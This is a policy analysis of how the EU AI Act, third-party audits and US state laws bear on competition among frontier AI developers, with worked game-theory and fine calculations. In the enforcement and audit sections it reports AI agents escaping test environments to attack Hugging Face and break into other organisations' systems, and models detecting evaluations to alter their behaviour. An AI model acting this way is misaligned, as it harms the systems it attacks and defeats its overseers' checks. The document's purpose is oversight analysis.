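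### What the Commission can do to a provider

For a year after August 2025, nobody could enforce the duties of general-purpose model providers. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* explains that the Commission only gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

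An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August 2026 sets out the procedure. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers how a provider must give access to its model, how the Commission selects experts, and how the provider can reply to preliminary findings before any fine.

The ceilings for fines depend on the breach. For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies.

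| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned form of AI | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models, under Article 101 | €15 million or 3% |

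A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could thus pay up to €600 million for breaching its duties on systemic risk. That is a large fine, but a company that expects the leading model to be worth many billions might still find it profitable to risk it. Losing access to the EU market could be a much heavier penalty, depending on how much of its business the company does there, and therefore on how much influence one large market has over worldwide competition.

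### Whether this is a technical compliance model

The high-risk rules offer the strongest support for the critics' description. The EU modelled their structure on laws for physical products, leaves much of their technical content to standards bodies, and lets most providers certify themselves. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) questions how much such rules can achieve. Dobbe works in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the combination of equipment, people and organisations. He argues that safety belongs to the whole system in which software operates, so nobody can establish it by examining the software alone.

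He distinguishes safety from reliability. A facial recognition system can work perfectly and still do grave harm if its owner uses it to persecute people. But AI weather forecasts for aviation can be wrong without making flights unsafe, because crews have live measurements and training for sudden changes. Similarly, the exam grader might agree with human examiners on nearly every essay in a test and still treat pupils unfairly at a school where one teacher has 200 scripts to check and approves them all unread.

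Dobbe concludes that product-safety standards can never be sufficient because they focus too much on technical measures. He also cites research by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that the technology industry dominates the bodies that write AI standards. If so, the regulated companies have a large say in what counts as compliance.

A technical standard cannot guarantee safe use, but the AI Act's high-risk rules are not purely technical. They require human oversight and instructions for users, and in some cases a school that uses a high-risk system must make its own assessment. However, a provider can meet much of this through design and documentation alone. The provider of a grading system can design and document a button for overruling a grade, but whether the teacher has time to use it depends on the school.

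The bans are the clearest exception to the technical compliance model. No standard or certificate will make it legal to sell schools software that reads pupils' emotions in class, however accurate it is. The EU can therefore forbid a kind of AI, but none of the bans limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop it.

The critics' description is largely correct for high-risk systems, but it is a weak objection there because companies selling exam-grading systems are not in the race that worries the critics. These companies may be tempted to skimp on testing to undercut one another, but all of them will face the same requirements when they sell to European schools, so none gains a legal advantage by staying outside the EU. A compliance framework is well suited to this kind of ordinary competition within one market.

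The rules for general-purpose models fit the technical compliance model less well. Systemic risk concerns effects on society, and no fixed test can show that a model poses none. The Code's chapter on systemic risk also covers how a company is managed, and the Commission can withdraw a model based on its own evaluation. Dobbe wrote in February 2025, five months before the final Code, when its drafters had put technical and non-technical matters into separate working groups. He hoped the Code might cover some of what product standards leave out, and to some extent it does.

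These rules are still a compliance framework in the way that matters most to the case for treaties, because the AI Office examines how each provider handles its own models. The provider also writes much of the standard it must meet. It chooses its levels of dangerous capability, its safety margin and its criteria for acceptable risk, though the AI Office can challenge them later. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents. It is also a problem in a race. The Act sets no common ceiling on capability and no common pace of development, so a provider that sets a cautious limit has no assurance that its rivals will set the same one.

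In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish report, the EU's commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, says that worldwide competition is now so tough that companies may release products without testing them enough. The Act responds by making each company test. Even if it bound all the leading companies alike, they could still race ahead with models that pass.

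EU law may even make it harder for companies to slow down together. Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, notes that Amodei's proposal for leading developers to coordinate the pace of AI could fall under the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition, especially if it held back innovation or put new entrants at a disadvantage. He thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible as long as they don't keep rivals out of the market. The AI Act contains no exemption from competition law for developers who agree to act cautiously.

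### Agents from several firms

An AI agent can expose weaknesses in both regimes. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system's boundaries can be identified when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a clearly separate role. The exam grader more or less satisfies all three assumptions.

Their main example of an agent that does not is Claude, which Anthropic put in charge of a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver goods in person, dressed in a blazer and tie. A later version with better oversight did much better at Anthropic, but that success did not carry over to the offices of the Wall Street Journal, where the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live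 fish.

Article 15's accuracy requirement is difficult to apply to such a system. Accuracy presupposes a correct answer, as when software recognises objects in labelled photographs. Gardhouse and colleagues contrast this with an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Often no single decision would be correct. The robustness requirement is closer to the real concern, but it is hard to meet with current technology.

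The difficulties grow when several firms are involved. Suppose a bank's lending agent comes from one firm and gets information from a second firm's identity checker and a third firm's credit data collector. The identity checker reports a probable match, the collector adds another person's debts to the applicant's file, and the lending agent refuses the loan. Each of the three may have worked within its provider's declared limits.

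The Act addresses this version of the problem. Assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the firm that provides the lending system must manage the risks of the whole arrangement. Article 25 also requires it to have written agreements with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. But when agents deal with one another over the internet without any contract between their providers, as the agents of buyers and sellers might, nobody has put the combined system together, so it has no provider to meet these requirements.

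Both regimes mention the effects agents have on one another. Article 15 refers to errors due to "interaction with natural persons or other systems", and the Code lists coordination failures and collusion with other AI systems among the sources of systemic risk. But a provider can test for these only with agents it can access, and its rivals keep releasing new ones. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands, and argue that making each provider disclose more about its own product will not solve it.

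Draft EU guidelines from May 2026 address one loophole by treating a general-purpose agent as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A bare disclaimer is not enough if such uses remain feasible and foreseeable. The June 2026 amendments are more lenient when a customer adapts a system for a high-risk use. The original provider must normally help with documentation and testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in that way.

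Supervision is divided too. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models and systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. National authorities oversee most other systems. An investigation of the refused loan could therefore involve several authorities, each with part of the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues think regulators need to monitor agents more continuously than current intermittent checks allow. Two of the three work at The Future Society, which campaigns for stronger enforcement of the Act, but the gap they identify follows from the law's division of roles.

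### Models that escape during testing

In mid-July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models left OpenAI's closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had entered the computer systems of three organisations without authorisation during tests.

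Loss of control and cyber offence are two of the four risks that the Code requires every provider to examine. Yet the Act may not apply to either incident. Article 2(6), which excludes scientific research, does not seem to fit models that a company intends to sell. The greater obstacle to applying the Act is Article 2(8), which excludes research and testing before release.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers think this puts testing outside the Act's scope. Huijts also concludes that the Act generally doesn't cover internal research models and tests before release. He finds that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, does little to cover them either. It requires very large platforms and search engines to reduce systemic risks, but hardly applies to an internal model that is not part of the platform's service.

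The Commission disagrees, at least in part. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. But if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official says happened with Hugging Face, the Act applies. Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first legal battles with the companies.

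The official's reading fits the purpose of the Act better than its wording, though parts of the text support it. Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act, and Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. A company also places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and OpenAI did not supply Hugging Face with the model that attacked it.

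The Commission's position is stronger for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it, because Article 2(8) covers only what happens before a model reaches the market. The Commission could also act indirectly, by investigating whether a provider properly manages the systemic risks of its models on the EU market and keeps them secure, as the Act requires. An escape from one of the provider's test environments is a reason to investigate, and the Commission could do so without a ruling on whether the escape itself broke the law. Only the EU's courts can settle what Article 2(8) excludes.

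The Code covers the period before release more clearly than the Act does. Its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, commit to assessing and reducing systemic risk throughout a model's life, and to using the results when deciding whether to continue developing it. They can run lighter tests during development but must complete a full assessment before release. Because the Code is voluntary, it cannot create a legal duty where the Act does not apply.

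The Act is even harder to apply to a model that a company never releases. If a developer uses its best model only to write its own software and speed up its own research, it has not placed the model on the market, so the Act generally does not apply. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, leaves room for exceptions where internal use is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. If the developer later releases the model, the Code requires it to describe in its report how it has used the model, including in developing other models, but the AI Office may then be learning about risks that are months old.

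This limits what the Act can do about a race, because a model that helps its developer build the next one gives an advantage before any customer sees it. Musk suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, a form of restraint that would also keep those capabilities largely outside the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them, according to officials cited in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Days later, the Commission gained its new powers, and before the end of August it used them to send information requests to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. It sent questions on safety to about ten developers of the most advanced models and questions on copyright and training data to about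 20 companies, Virkkunen later told TVN24. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

Constantin reports that the safety questions cover security (including whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of), evaluation by outsiders, and monitoring of how people use the models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Constantin takes this from Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which describes the Commission as investigating the two companies. But an information request is legally an earlier step, which Boursorama says comes before a possible formal investigation.

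In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It has also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. By late November no fine, market restriction or formal finding of a breach seems to have followed.

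Four months is not long for a new regulator with a disputed mandate, and it must let a company defend itself before fining it. Because of the requests, companies that could choose in July what to tell the Commission now risk a fine if they withhold an answer or give a misleading one.

The AI Office is small for its task. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission on security. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can also alert the AI Office to systemic risks, which can prompt an evaluation. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* mentions a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. But the experts serve part-time, and most have jobs in universities.

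In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the European Commission says it means to address the Code's four risks as well as threats to fundamental rights. Some campaigners doubt information requests will be enough to deal with them. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups ask for the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them.

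The letter argues that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers report about themselves, and asks the EU to build its own capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has the legal power to make these checks, since it can demand access to a model and bring in outside experts. It would need enough skilled people to use that access, and reliable tests.

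## What an audit can establish, and what it cannot

The EU's AI Office is one of several bodies that now examine AI companies from outside, or soon will, and such examinations are often called audits. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent, evidence-based evaluation, usually of compliance with a standard set in advance. Critics of compliance frameworks complain that auditors miss things or lie, and better auditing can answer that complaint. Their separate complaint is that even a perfect audit of every company would leave the race between them as it was.

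### Three things people call an audit

An auditor can test a model, examine how a company works, or check whether a company has kept a particular promise.

| | Evidence | Who usually pays | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model's answers and actions, and sometimes its internal workings | The developer, though regulators and researchers also run tests | The model stayed within the limits on these tests |
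| Examining procedures | Documents, system logs and interviews with staff | The company | The company follows the procedures examined |
| Checking a promise | Records of the conduct promised, such as how much computing a company used | Whoever needs others to believe the promise | The company kept the promise during the period checked |

Outsiders can run some model tests without the developer's permission. As Verma and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and found that it was biased against defendants of colour. A test result applies only to the version tested, so a changed model needs a new test.

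A company can have excellent procedures on paper and still build a dangerous model, if the procedures don't address the danger. It can also fail an audit because its records are poor. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation as optional, because it takes time and they work on several projects at once. Many companies have internal audit teams. These teams can find problems early, but outsiders tend not to trust them, partly because companies rarely publish the teams' findings.

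Checking whether a company kept a promise is a narrower task. Suppose OpenAI wanted to prove that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. An auditor would look at records of what its chips were doing in those weeks. The result would interest a rival deciding whether to pause too, but it would not show whether OpenAI's models are safe.

### Factory audits in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on what makes auditors tell the truth comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit an audit every year. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

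The system had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory, cost roughly 40,000.

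Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories, and for a random half of them they changed the rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
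- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The reform made false passes 80 percent less likely. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the same auditors reported higher pollution at the factories where the new rules applied. This suggests that the main problem was how the market rewarded auditors.

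The factories also became cleaner, because the regulator was prepared to act on the audits. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings vary), and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so these had the most to fear from an honest report.

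Because the experiment tested the changes as a package, it can't show how much each contributed, although other evidence in the study suggests that pay for accuracy helped. Duflo and colleagues also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries. AI differs in at least two ways. Engineers with the right equipment can repeat a measurement of sulphur dioxide, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for the risk of losing control of a model, so two honest evaluators could disagree about it, and a re-check would not necessarily show who was right. Random assignment also works best with many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and the number of organisations that can competently test a frontier model is probably much smaller.

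Central payment has neither problem. A government could collect a fee from AI companies and pay their auditors itself, even if there were only three auditors and they all used imperfect tests.

### Hiring software in New York City

Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports, but in New York City researchers had trouble finding any reports. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for race and gender bias every year. The employer must publish the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

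For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in the law's first autumn, as job seekers would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two employers could use the same program and correctly reach opposite answers, because one gives its score more weight. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that has nothing to audit. Most employers in their sample hire Cornell University graduates,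 so other employers might behave differently.

The few published audits report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, for example, the ratio is 0.7. By a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were that low, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

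Employers had good reason to hide a bad result. Breaking the law costs $500 to $1,500 a day, while published evidence of bias could help an applicant or a federal agency win a case that would cost the employer much more. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so compliance depends on publishing the audit, whatever the result.

The city did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because the city handled complaints badly and reviewed companies inaccurately. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found very few, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

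Laws on frontier AI can avoid part of this problem by using a compute threshold. A developer can't escape the threshold by describing its use of a model differently, the way an employer in New York can escape the law there. Outsiders may still not know how much computing the developer used. The incentive to hide bad results is harder to remove, but a law that requires companies to send full reports to a regulator deals with it better than one that relies on companies to publish their own.

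### Access to the model

Many employers in New York rent their software from a vendor. Usually, neither they nor the auditors they hire can see how it works inside or what data the vendor trained it on. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) shows that the same law leaves open how the auditor gets access to the system, what evidence to collect, and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out data from certain periods, as long as the report says so.

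A frontier developer can decide how much of its model an auditor sees, unless the law specifies the access required. It has legitimate reasons to be careful, since leaked weights could let a thief run the model without safeguards. But an auditor who can only send a model questions, as any customer can, may find dangerous behaviour but can't show that the model has none, and can't examine a model that the company has not released.

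More access solves only part of the problem. A factory that knows when the auditor is coming can run its filters that day, which is one reason the re-checks in Gujarat were unannounced. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), recent AI models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, even when the evaluators have full access to the weights and training logs.

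### If every audit were perfect

Suppose auditors solved all these problems and never made a mistake. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, going Fast gains a lab 1 point whatever its rival does. Now suppose a new law requires both labs to pass an audit before releasing a model, and the standard is one month of tests for dangerous capabilities, with safeguards for any found. A Careful lab tests for six months, as it would have without the law, while a Fast lab tests for one month, adds the safeguards and releases its model. Both labs pass, and both certificates are accurate.

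If the audit lowers each lab's payoff by half a point through fees and staff time, it does so whether the lab is Careful or Fast. Going Fast is still 1 point better, so both labs still go Fast.

This calculation leaves out the audit's benefits. If the tests catch the most dangerous models, the race becomes less risky and both labs may be better off than without audits, which is a good reason to have them. But the labs still race, so they miss the better outcome they would reach if both were Careful.

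Safe-looking results for individual models also don't guarantee a safe total. Imagine a standard that accepts any model with no more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. If ten labs each release one such model, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6 percent.

Every auditor was right to pass the model they examined. If competition pushes each lab to release two models a year instead of one, the annual risk rises to about 18 percent, and all twenty models still pass. Gujarat's audits have a similar limit. They measure pollutant concentrations where the water leaves each factory, so if new factories open along a river, they can all pass while the river gets dirtier.

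The result is different if the standard limits what the labs compete over. Suppose a rule forbids both labs from releasing a model until they have tested it for six months, or caps the computing power they can use to train it. A lab that goes Fast now fails the audit, and a penalty can follow. As before, the penalty must exceed 1 point and must apply to both labs.

Reliability matters here too, because a lab will discount a penalty it may never face. If the penalty is 2 points and auditors catch every breach, going Fast loses more than it gains. If they catch only 40 percent of breaches, the penalty averages 0.8 points, and both labs go Fast again. The penalty would have to exceed 2.5 points to deter them. A rule on pace therefore needs good auditors, large penalties or both.

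The critics are therefore right that checking firms one by one does not change the race when the standards, like those in the AI Act, set no common pace of development. Checks could change it if they enforced a standard that did set one.

### Audits as reassurance

A stronger defense of audits is that they let competitors learn about one another. That information could be decisive in a stag hunt, where each lab prefers to be Careful as long as its rival is too.

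Suppose a lab thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival is Careful. With the scores used earlier, being Careful is then worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points on average, and going Fast is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. The lab goes Fast, although it would prefer that both were Careful. Then an auditor examines the rival and passes it. If this auditor always passes a Careful lab but also wrongly passes 30 percent of Fast ones, the chance that the rival is Careful rises to

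0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 69 percent.

Being Careful is now worth about 2.8 points and going Fast about 2.4, so the lab slows down without any penalty. The audit did not need to be very good, but an auditor who wrongly passed 80 percent of Fast labs would have raised the chance to only 45 percent, and the lab would have kept racing.

None of this helps in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, an audit can help a lab decide whether to slow down, but only if it shows whether the lab's rival has slowed down. Model tests mostly show how capable the rival's models are.

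Telling companies about their rivals' capabilities could make the race more dangerous. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, bitter rivals took fewer safety precautions when they knew each other's capabilities, although a later article on races between states mostly found the opposite. Publishing detailed capability results would add little to an audit scheme, so auditors could give them only to a regulator and publish whether each company has kept to an agreed limit.

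Checking whether a lab has kept a promise is thus the most useful kind of audit for reassurance. It still gives some information about capability, since a lab that has kept to a cap on computing probably doesn't have a model that needed ten times that much computing. The audit must also catch a breach before the other labs fall far behind, and a yearly audit could easily be too slow.

Audits also need an agreed or legally required standard to check against. If labs have agreed on a pace of development, or a law has set one, audits can help each lab trust that the others are keeping to it. If not, an auditor can only report that each lab is following its own plan.

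### The audit schemes of 2026

Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to admit, come closest to providing the continuous information that a stag hunt requires. With employee-like access, they could see unreleased models and would probably notice a change in the pace of development long before a yearly auditor did. They would also cover the period before release, to which the AI Act may not apply.

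But the pledges are voluntary, and Anthropic has dropped a safety pledge before. The results from Gujarat suggest that much will depend on who chooses and pays the evaluators, and on whether a company can replace one whose findings it dislikes. Competitors also need to hear at least some of what the evaluators learn, because findings kept inside a company may make its models safer but can't reassure anyone else. The evaluators would also need a definite limit to check, such as a cap on computing, because an auditor can't pass or fail a company on a vague pledge to go slower.

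Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315), which became law on 6 July 2026, requires audits of developers' procedures. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the strictest requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. From 2028, an independent auditor must check every year whether the developer complies with its framework. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full report, and the public gets a redacted version.

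Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification. California and New York passed similar laws in 2025, but neither required yearly audits. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York's law required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough for the law to cover it. State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so companies may treat the states' rules as national.

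The Illinois law avoids some of New York City's mistakes. Companies above the two thresholds have little room to argue that it doesn't cover them. Because the state receives the full reports, a developer can't hide a bad audit by not posting it. From January 2027, the law also prohibits material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework.

The Illinois approach is closer to the old system in Gujarat in how it treats auditors. The developer must hire the auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft. That would rule out owning the developer's shares, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The attorney general can seek up to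 $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company subject to the full set of duties, $3 million is at most 0.6 percent of a year's revenue, while the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models 3 percent.

The technology industry had a different objection. In CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, a representative of TechNet, an association of technology executives, warned that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" because there are no established national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. His reply leaves open what auditors should measure, which was TechNet's concern. The law partly avoids that question by having auditors compare a company with its own framework.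 This makes their task more manageable, but a company with an undemanding framework can pass more easily than one with a strict one. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which does not require either to slow down.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further in one respect, because it covers how companies control their models during training as well as after release. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers. First, the company monitors its models' capabilities and tries to keep them from breaking into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work.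 Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The Accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) points out that it also has no legal force. A company can therefore choose a lenient auditor or stop taking part, and the main consequence would be embarrassment. An outside check on controls might still have prevented some of the summer's escapes from test environments.

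The most promising part of the Accord for addressing the race may be its least specific provision, which has the signatories meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. They include both companies that have called for a slowdown and companies that want to press ahead. In principle, they could agree on a minimum testing period and let outside auditors confirm that everyone observes it. But Trump has refused to slow American AI down, and an agreement on pace between competitors could also raise problems under competition law. All six signatories are American, so Chinese developers would remain outside any such standard.

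## Whether the rules of one large market can change worldwide competition

Companies can become subject to the same rules without a treaty if they all want to sell in the same market. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and a developer from California or Hangzhou that wants to sell to them has the same duties as one from Paris. Complying doesn't put a company at a disadvantage in that market, because its rivals must comply too. This is the strongest argument for compliance law as a remedy for the race, but it applies only to developers that need the EU market, and only if EU rules change what they do elsewhere.

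### One version or two

In a 2012 article, the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the EU's influence on markets outside its territory the "Brussels effect". She distinguishes a de facto form, in which companies apply EU rules to everything they sell because a single version is cheaper, from a de jure form, in which other governments write similar rules into their own laws. A company can drop a worldwide practice once it no longer saves money, and rivals that don't sell in the EU may never adopt it. A foreign copy of the law binds those rivals too, but only as strictly as the foreign government writes and enforces it.

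Bradford gives five conditions for the de facto form. The market must be large, its regulators must be able to enforce their rules, and those rules must be stricter than rules elsewhere. The regulated activity must be unable to move away, as when a rule protects consumers in Europe regardless of where the seller is. Finally, making separate versions for the EU and the rest of the world must be impractical or too expensive.

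Apple's response to two EU laws shows why the last condition matters. When the EU required a common charging port, Apple switched its new iPhones to that port worldwide. When another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU. Companies can often vary software by territory more easily than hardware.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in a 2022 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They expected parts of the planned AI Act to spread in both ways, particularly through large American companies with high-risk systems. The report predates the Act's present rules for general-purpose models. In their analysis, the cost of keeping two versions depends on how early in development the versions must diverge. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and an EU rule on training data adds $20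 million. Training one compliant model for everyone would cost $520 million, while training a separate model for Europe would bring the total to $1.02 billion. But if the company can comply by switching off a feature for European users, it will probably keep the feature for everyone else.

The effects of a rule on pace would be especially easy to confine to Europe. If the EU required six months of testing before sale, a developer could release its model in the United States immediately and in Europe six months later. Europeans would get older models, and developers would keep competing as fast as before. Safety evaluations have more effect outside Europe, because tests done for the AI Office usually concern the same model that customers use in other countries.

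Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, makes this the basis of a strategy. He wants the AI Office to require a standard summary of each evaluation, stating which version the evaluators tested, what access they had and which methods they used. A regulator in Tokyo could then decide, without repeating the evaluation, whether it was good enough. He expects that without a common format, a company would have to prepare five different packages. He concedes that countries with ambitions to build AI may prefer their own checks, even at a higher cost. The United States and China are the clearest examples, so the strategy is weakest in the two countries where the race is most intense.

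### Signatures, state laws and delayed products

More than two dozen companies had signed the Code of Practice by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but the Act's underlying duties still apply to it. Most of the competing American companies thus accepted the same procedure for systemic risk, while none of the leading Chinese developers had signed.

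It is harder to tell how much the Code changed what its signatories do. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities in 2023, so some of the ideas they agreed to were their own. The law does make some of those ideas harder to abandon. In February 2026, Anthropic was able to drop its pledge to pause, but it must assess and reduce systemic risk for as long as it offers its most capable models in the EU.

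The evidence that American states copied the Code is also ambiguous. California's law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York's law is similar. Both ideas are in the Code. But in 2024, before the Code existed, California's legislature passed a bill requiring safety plans, which the governor vetoed. The Code and the state laws may both have drawn on companies' own policies. The states also left out the EU's strongest power, the power to take a model off the market.

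Companies have often responded to EU law by delaying products. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU about four months after the United States and Britain, following questions from the Irish data protection authority. Apple postponed its AI features for European iPhones because of EU competition rules for large platforms. In 2024 Meta withheld models that could process images from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. These cases mostly concern laws other than the AI Act, and several of the delays were temporary. They show that companies can treat Europe separately, which weakens the Brussels effect, but also that companies usually want to release their products there eventually.

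### Whether the penalties are large enough

The Act's penalties must also outweigh what a company could gain by breaking it. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion. The maximum fine for breaching its duties as a provider of general-purpose models is 3 percent of that, or $1.2 billion, about eleven days of sales. If the company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of receiving that fine, the expected cost is $300 million.

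Suppose the company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU and keeps half of that revenue as profit. Losing the market for a year would then cost it $4 billion.

| Sanction | Cost if imposed | Expected cost at a one-in-four chance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| One year out of the EU market | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| Three years out of the EU market | $12 billion | $3 billion |

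If skipping a round of tests would save the company $100 million, the fine alone is enough to deter it. A lead in the race could be worth much more. Suppose the lead is worth $20 billion and breaking the rules raises the company's chance of winning it by 10 percentage points. The breach is then worth $2 billion, so the fine would not deter the company even if it were certain to be imposed. A one-year exclusion would deter it only if the chance of exclusion were above 50 percent, and a three-year exclusion only if the chance were above about 17 percent.

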